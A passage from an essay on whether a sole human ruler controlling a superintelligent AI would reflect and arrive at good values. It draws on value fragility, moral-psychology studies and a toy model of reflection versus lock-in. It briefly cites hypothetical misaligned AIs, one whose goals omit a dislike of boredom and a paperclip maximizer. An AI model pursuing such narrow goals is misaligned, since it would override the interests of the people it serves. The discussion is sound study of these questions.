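| A mathematician is miserable but longs to finish a proof | Remove the longing | Help her finish |
| A man is happy because he wrongly believes his wife loves him | Leave him deceived | Tell him, if he would want to know |
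| What to do with distant galaxies | Fill them with minds in constant bliss | Fill them with people whose varied projects succeed |

The last row matters most for a near-best future, because nearly all the resources are in those galaxies. The first ruler's blissful minds may hardly want anything, so the second ruler would consider them almost worthless. The second ruler's people spend much of their time struggling, which the first would consider a terrible waste. Each ruler would therefore think the other had wasted most of the universe, even though both had built a paradise by their own standards.

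If one powerholder valued happiness and another valued people's success at what they care about, the two might compromise on a shared world where people are both very happy and successful in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in such bargains than in everyone coming to agree, but bargains are possible only when there is more than one powerholder.

Two rulers who both chose pleasure as their goal would still have to decide which pleasures are best and what sort of mind has the most of them. Parfit wrote that quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy have no obvious quality in common. If he was right, there may be no fact about which of these pleasures the galaxies should contain.

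### Do small differences grow?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is *fragile*, meaning that an AI with almost the right goals could produce a future worth almost nothing. For example, an AI whose goals left out our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and have everyone repeat it forever. Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to humans. Some of his friends would be content to repeat something wonderful endlessly, or to live happily inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, putting one of them in charge might be nearly as bad as putting in charge an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

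Two people who agree about ordinary choices, such as whether to steal from the poor, may disagree wildly about extreme ones that neither has ever faced. This becomes a worry when someone searches very hard for the best option. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end in different cities, so a passenger who gets off early can take any train. Carlsmith's own example is that a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would agree on most charities. With unlimited power, however, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

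Whether a small difference in values is disastrous depends on how much better the best options are than the excellent ones. Suppose a ruler and one of her subjects each score a million possible futures, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The ruler's favourite will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her scale and, on average, about 4.4 on the subject's, where his own favourite would have scored about 4.9. If value rises in proportion to the score, the subject gets about 90 per cent of the possible improvement over an average future, so the difference does him little harm.

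If each extra point on the scale makes a future twenty times as valuable, the same half-point shortfall typically leaves him with about a quarter of the value of his favourite future. With a correlation of 0.7, the shortfall would be about 1.5 points, and he would typically get about 1 per cent of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value is distributed roughly this way, with a few futures far better than all the rest. If they are wrong, human differences may matter much less than Carlsmith's argument implies.

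Carlsmith doesn't claim that value is fragile in this way. He says someone would have to show when and why two people's values diverge, and he finds it suspicious that the argument, taken far enough, would lead him to distrust his own future self for having read a book. But he also calls the belief that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

He also thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that cared only about paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and might well make the future pleasant. This fits the calculation, in which a correlation of 0.7 still puts the ruler's choice about 3.4 standard deviations above average by her subject's standards. The subject may lose most of what was possible and still live better than anyone does today.

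### The order in which a ruler hears the arguments

If reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, it shouldn't matter which arguments they heard first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They used moral puzzles, including two about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, you can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards a single person, and in the other, only by pushing someone in front of it.

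People who considered the push first tended to judge the switch more harshly, probably because they wanted to be consistent. The order affected the more than 300 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Philosophers use such principles to decide new cases, so the order in which they happen to consider cases could influence many later judgements.

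In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. The order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. It also had just as much effect on philosophers who said they already had a settled opinion or were experts on the issue.

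A brief pause during an online survey is very different from a century of thought, and the philosophers were choosing between answers that many sensible people find close. None of them changed their mind about an obvious moral question. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that skill and consistency are enough to cancel out an arbitrary starting point. The wish to be consistent seems to be partly why the starting point mattered, since people adjusted their second answer to fit their first.

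The ruler could have the AI present the cases in every possible order. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that future people will be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each with a different starting point. If all of the ruler's simulations reached the same answer, she could trust it much more. If they reached many different answers, she would have to choose among them using the values she was trying to check.

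Some experiences can't be reordered so easily, a problem David Sobel raised for full-information theories in 1994. To compare an Amish life with a worldly one, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has already lived in New York can't find out what it is like to be Amish and never to have known anything else. He could erase his memories between lives and recover them all at the end, but once he remembered everything, he might not judge either life as he did while living it.

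### How much agreement each standard needs

Rulers can govern humanely without agreeing on much about what is good. A ruler who valued pleasure and one who valued satisfied preferences would both cure malaria, as would almost anyone who wished people well. Reflection would probably also reduce persecution when the ruler's hatred depends on false beliefs, such as the medieval rumor that Jews poisoned wells.

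Careful reflection may not help if the ruler thinks that people deserve to suffer, because that belief can survive it. Kant argued that if the people of an island decided to disband and leave, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though this would protect nobody. A ruler who reflected as hard as Kant might reach a similar view about a much larger group. Some of the people who told Althaus and colleagues that they would create a hell might change their minds if they learned more about why people do wrong, but others could accept all the facts and still want the punishment.

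Good rule also requires agreement on freedom. The ruler who values satisfied preferences would probably grant freedom, since most people want to run their own lives, but the one who values pleasure might remove the mathematician's longing without asking her. Herd's prediction that most people would come to value others' freedom is therefore important, and it is less certain than the prediction that they would want others to be healthy. Jackson and Medvedev found countries drifting apart mostly on questions about how far people may live as they choose. But a ruler could govern well without having exactly the right theory of freedom, since many different theories would let people speak, worship, marry and leave.

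If, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, partial agreement is not enough to reach one. A sole ruler would have to be right about pleasure, which minds can feel it, how many people there should be, and how to weigh all of this against everything else that might matter. A ruler who was right about most of these could still waste most of the universe. The rare people committed to doing good would have better odds, but Forethought found that a randomly chosen ruler is unlikely to be one of them.

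A ruler could protect against her own mistakes by asking the AI what a thousand other people would have concluded after equally careful reflection. If they all reached different conclusions, she would have good reason to doubt her own and to let others decide what to do with the distant galaxies. But their disagreement would matter to her only if she cared about being right. If she simply wanted as much bliss as possible, she would have no reason to give up any galaxies because other people wanted something else.

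## Would the ruler choose to reflect and act on the result?

Even if careful reflection would lead most rulers to good values, a ruler would still have to choose to reflect, accept conclusions she didn't expect, and act on them. Most of us rethink our behaviour when a friend stops calling or a marriage goes wrong, but a sole ruler could carry on unchanged for as long as she liked.

### Why a comfortable ruler might never begin

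Herd thinks comfort improves people. The commenter who compared the ruler to a pampered three-year-old thought it would more often make her complacent. He accepted that some people use wealth and leisure to become better, but thought they often do so because something in their lives feels wrong. They tend to try entertainment and shopping first, and work on themselves only when they can no longer distract themselves. A superintelligence could supply better distractions than anyone has ever had, so the ruler might never try to improve herself.

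A three-year-old learns that other children have feelings partly because they cry, hit back or refuse to play. If an AI smoothed over every quarrel, she would have to ask to be taught this, and she wouldn't know to ask. An adult ruler learned most such lessons long ago, but she may never have learned what it is like to depend on someone else's good mood for food and shelter. Once she controls the AI, she won't learn it unless she asks.

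She could order the AI to make her wiser with as little hardship as possible. The commenter doubted that most people would think of this. Herd answers that she has unlimited time, and that boredom or curiosity will eventually lead her to try something new. Even if the chance of her giving the order were only 1 in 100,000 each day, she would have about a two in three chance of giving it within 300 years.

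The appeal to boredom conflicts with another part of Herd's argument. He expects the ruler to be happy because, unlike the bored and cranky kings of the past, she will control her own experiences and even her own mind. If so, she could have the AI cure her boredom, which would be much quicker than rethinking her life. Curiosity is a more promising motive, since happy people can be curious. However, she may be curious about black holes but not about whether she treats people well.

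A ruler who thinks she is already good has even less reason to reflect. One critic of Herd imagined good people who would never torture anyone, but would set up "incentives" for bad people to improve and say that any resulting misery was the bad people's own choice. Herd replied that the incentives needn't be unpleasant, because better behaviour could bring more enjoyment. The critic answered that Herd had begun to make the plan sound acceptable, and asked why a ruler who was sure she was good would want an AI's help with being good. This is a little unfair to Herd, who had also said he wasn't sure anyone should design incentives to change people. But it is easy to imagine a ruler having the same conversation with her AI and ending it satisfied with herself.

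Herd also says that ordinary goodwill may be enough without any change in the ruler's values. It probably is enough for dealing with hunger and disease, but it won't help with harms the ruler doesn't recognise as harms, such as the suffering of AI workers she regards as mere machines.

### Wanting whatever turns out to be best

A ruler will reliably follow a surprising conclusion only if she wants whatever turns out to be best (which philosophers call a *de dicto* desire), not just the particular thing she already believes is best (a *de re* desire).

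These desires can be hard to tell apart. Suppose she covers half the Earth with wild forest because she thinks nothing could be better. Either desire would lead her to plant the same trees, so her subjects couldn't tell which she had, and she might not know herself. The difference would show only if her AI found that most animals born there starve or get eaten within days, and that their misery outweighs everything good about the forest.

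In their paper for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare how people are likely to use AI with how politicians use advisers. Politicians pick people who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is badly mistaken. An environmentalist ruler might likewise ask the AI how best to protect nature, and a devout one might ask it to reason from scripture. Even without flattering them, the AI could correct thousands of their mistakes and never question the assumption each ruler started from, because neither had asked about it.

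Some people wouldn't act on the conclusions of their own reflection even if they knew what those conclusions were. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer may suspect that after countless years of honest thought, they would no longer see any reason to put their partner ahead of a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Hardly anyone would cancel the present because of this. The example is slightly unfair, since buying the present may well be right, but it shows how little weight people give to what they might conclude after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would call the idea of such reflection senseless, expect their present views to survive it, or find their wiser self unpleasantly alien.

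Even if the AI took the ruler through the arguments, she might struggle to follow in an afternoon what a simulated version of her had worked out over a million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. She would have to take the conclusion on trust, and she would do that only if she already wanted to defer to her wiser self. Herd could fairly reply that the ruler has centuries to learn, and that a patient priest with a superintelligent tutor would eventually understand online privacy.

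The ruler may also prefer not to know whether her conduct is wrong. If believing that something is wrong makes people less willing to do it, anyone who enjoys doing it has a reason to avoid the subject, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. A ruler who likes having human servants at court might never ask the AI how they feel about serving her.

### Which comes first, reflection or lock-in?

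Unlimited time helps only if the ruler doesn't first do something she can't undo. Suppose that each year she has a 1 per cent chance of starting open-ended reflection and a 2 per cent chance of making a bad decision permanent, such as ordering the AI to enforce one religion forever. Assume that the two never happen in the same year, and that whichever happens first prevents the other.

Something then happens in 3 per cent of years, and one time in three it is reflection. The chance that reflection comes first is therefore one in three, however long she lives. After a century there is a 32 per cent chance that she has begun to reflect, a 63 per cent chance that she has locked in the bad decision, and a 5 per cent chance that she has done neither. Living for another thousand years can only divide up that last 5 per cent. In general, with yearly chances *r* of reflection and *k* of lock-in,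 reflection comes first with probability

*r* / (*r* + *k*).

The percentages are invented, but they make it possible to see what would change the odds.

| Yearly chances | Chance that reflection comes first |
|---|---|
| Reflection 1%, lock-in 2% | 33% |
| Reflection 0.5%, lock-in 1% | 33% |
| Reflection 5%, lock-in 2% | 71% |
| Reflection 1%, lock-in 0.1% | 91% |
| Reflection starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, lock-in stays at 2% | 17% |
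| Reflection stays at 1%, lock-in starts at 2% and halves every 20 years | 64% |
| No lock-in possible for 50 years, then 1% and 2% | 60% |

A ruler's chance of reflecting before she gives a drastic order depends on the ratio between the rates at which she is likely to do each, so slowing both equally doesn't change it. If she grows complacent and reflection becomes less likely every year, her chance falls to about one in six. If she calms down after winning power and becomes less inclined to give drastic orders, as Herd expects, it rises to nearly two in three.

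Herd's strongest reply is that lock-in is much rarer than 2 per cent a year, since a ruler who binds herself gives up some of her freedom. If the rate were 0.1 per cent a year, he would be right to be optimistic. But a ruler can do permanent damage without meaning to bind herself. The writer who imagined the three-year-old pointed out that she might first make some other strange request about her own mind that left her never wanting to reflect. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* doubted that the ruler and the AI would stay separate. The ruler might add the AI's abilities to her own mind and not want to keep the human weakness of letting other people's arguments change her values.

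Kind rulers also have a reason to limit how much their values can change. In the same discussion, a defender of the optimistic view expected fairly good people to take steps to stop their morality from changing so much that it would horrify them now. Such steps would protect a ruler's subjects if she was in danger of becoming cruel. But they would also stop her from reaching correct conclusions that horrify her now, as religious toleration would have horrified a devout ruler in 1500.

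She might also start to reflect and not finish. If reflection takes twenty years and the 2 per cent annual risk continues throughout, she has a 67 per cent chance of finishing, which lowers the original one-in-three chance to about 22 per cent.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. On her first day, the ruler could tell the AI to refuse every irreversible order for fifty years, including an order to cancel this rule. She would give up very little, since she could still do anything she could undo. But she would have to think of the rule early, and the AI would have to recognise which orders are irreversible, which is hard for orders about how to raise children.

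### Does moral thinking change what people do?

Ethics professors have done far more moral reflection than most people, so their behavior is one test of whether reflection makes people act better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could also check what people actually did on some of these. The ethicists had somewhat stricter views on a few questions but didn't behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters.

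The gap is clearest for eating meat. About 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how many said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. When researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on nearly every measure, but they did report eating less meat.

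These surveys don't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had become chemists. Perhaps people who worry about their own conduct are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to average. An experiment avoids that problem. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, could watch a video with footage of factory farms, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other group did the same for charitable giving. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable effect on purchases, while Cokelet and Singer predicted that the meat group would buy less meat.

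Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals than snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

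The teaching assistants had chosen their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, so students may have responded to their teachers more than to the arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore used both vegetarian and non-vegetarian teachers in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Among students who took the class, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, but it didn't fall in a comparison group. Opinions shifted even among students whose teachers said they ate meat. But only 113 students had usable receipts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

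People often fail to do what they have just decided to do. Of the 248 students in the later trial who reported pledging to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, 59 didn't report keeping the pledge. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found in three randomised experiments that even very large changes in what people intended to eat didn't change what they ate. Changes in behaviour can also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of 215 students in ten economics classes, half of which learned about meat's effects on health and the climate and half about economic inequality. In the classes that learned about meat, the share of meals containing it fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The share hardly changed in the other classes.

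A ruler would find it much easier to act on her conclusions. A student has to resist a burger every day, but the ruler could tell the AI once to replace all farmed meat with something that tastes the same. If weak will explains most of the gap between the ethicists' opinions about eating meat and what they eat, an obedient AI would close most of that gap.

It wouldn't close the gap if people resist conclusions that threaten something they value. The students who had studied charity read an argument by Singer that it is wrong to buy expensive luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were less likely than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have reacted against the argument, or just better understood what they would have to give up. A ruler would find power the hardest luxury to give up, and an AI can't make an equivalent substitute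 for it. These students also studied ethics because a teacher assigned it, and nobody could require the ruler to do the same.

### How much do adults change?

Herd believes that people change over time much more than most of us assume. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies that had tested the same people's personalities more than once, and adjusted the results to a gap of about seven years. The correlation between tests was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at about age 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Adults keep changing, but less as they get older, and a future ruler is more likely to be 55 than 20.

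Encouragingly, Roberts and two colleagues pooled 92 samples in 2006 and found that people tend to become more conscientious and emotionally stable as they age, especially between 20 and 40, and somewhat more agreeable later on. This may be partly because people do better at work, in marriage and as parents when they are reliable and patient. If so, a ruler would lose some of the pressure that makes other adults mature, because everyone would have to put up with them anyway. Biological ageing may also contribute, but a ruler who had stopped ageing might lose that effect too.

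People also underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 adults either how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion". Some older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed, but the reports about personality roughly matched the changes other researchers had found by giving tests ten years apart.

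This weakens Herd's reason for thinking lock-in will be rare. A ruler who expects to want the same things in fifty years won't feel she is giving up much freedom by making her present values permanent.

Adults can change on purpose if they work at it. Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) gave 377 students weekly tasks over 15 weeks, such as starting a conversation with a stranger, to help them change traits they wanted to change. Completing the tasks predicted change, but just agreeing to do them didn't. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a phone app that coached 1,523 adults for three months. Users reported about half a standard deviation more change in the direction they wanted than people still waiting for the app, and the changes were still there three months later.

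A superintelligent coach could presumably do much better than a phone app, so a ruler who wanted to become kinder would have an excellent chance of succeeding. But the app's users chose their own goals, and most wanted to be calmer, better organised or more outgoing. A ruler who chose the same goals could become calmer about how she treats people without treating them any better.
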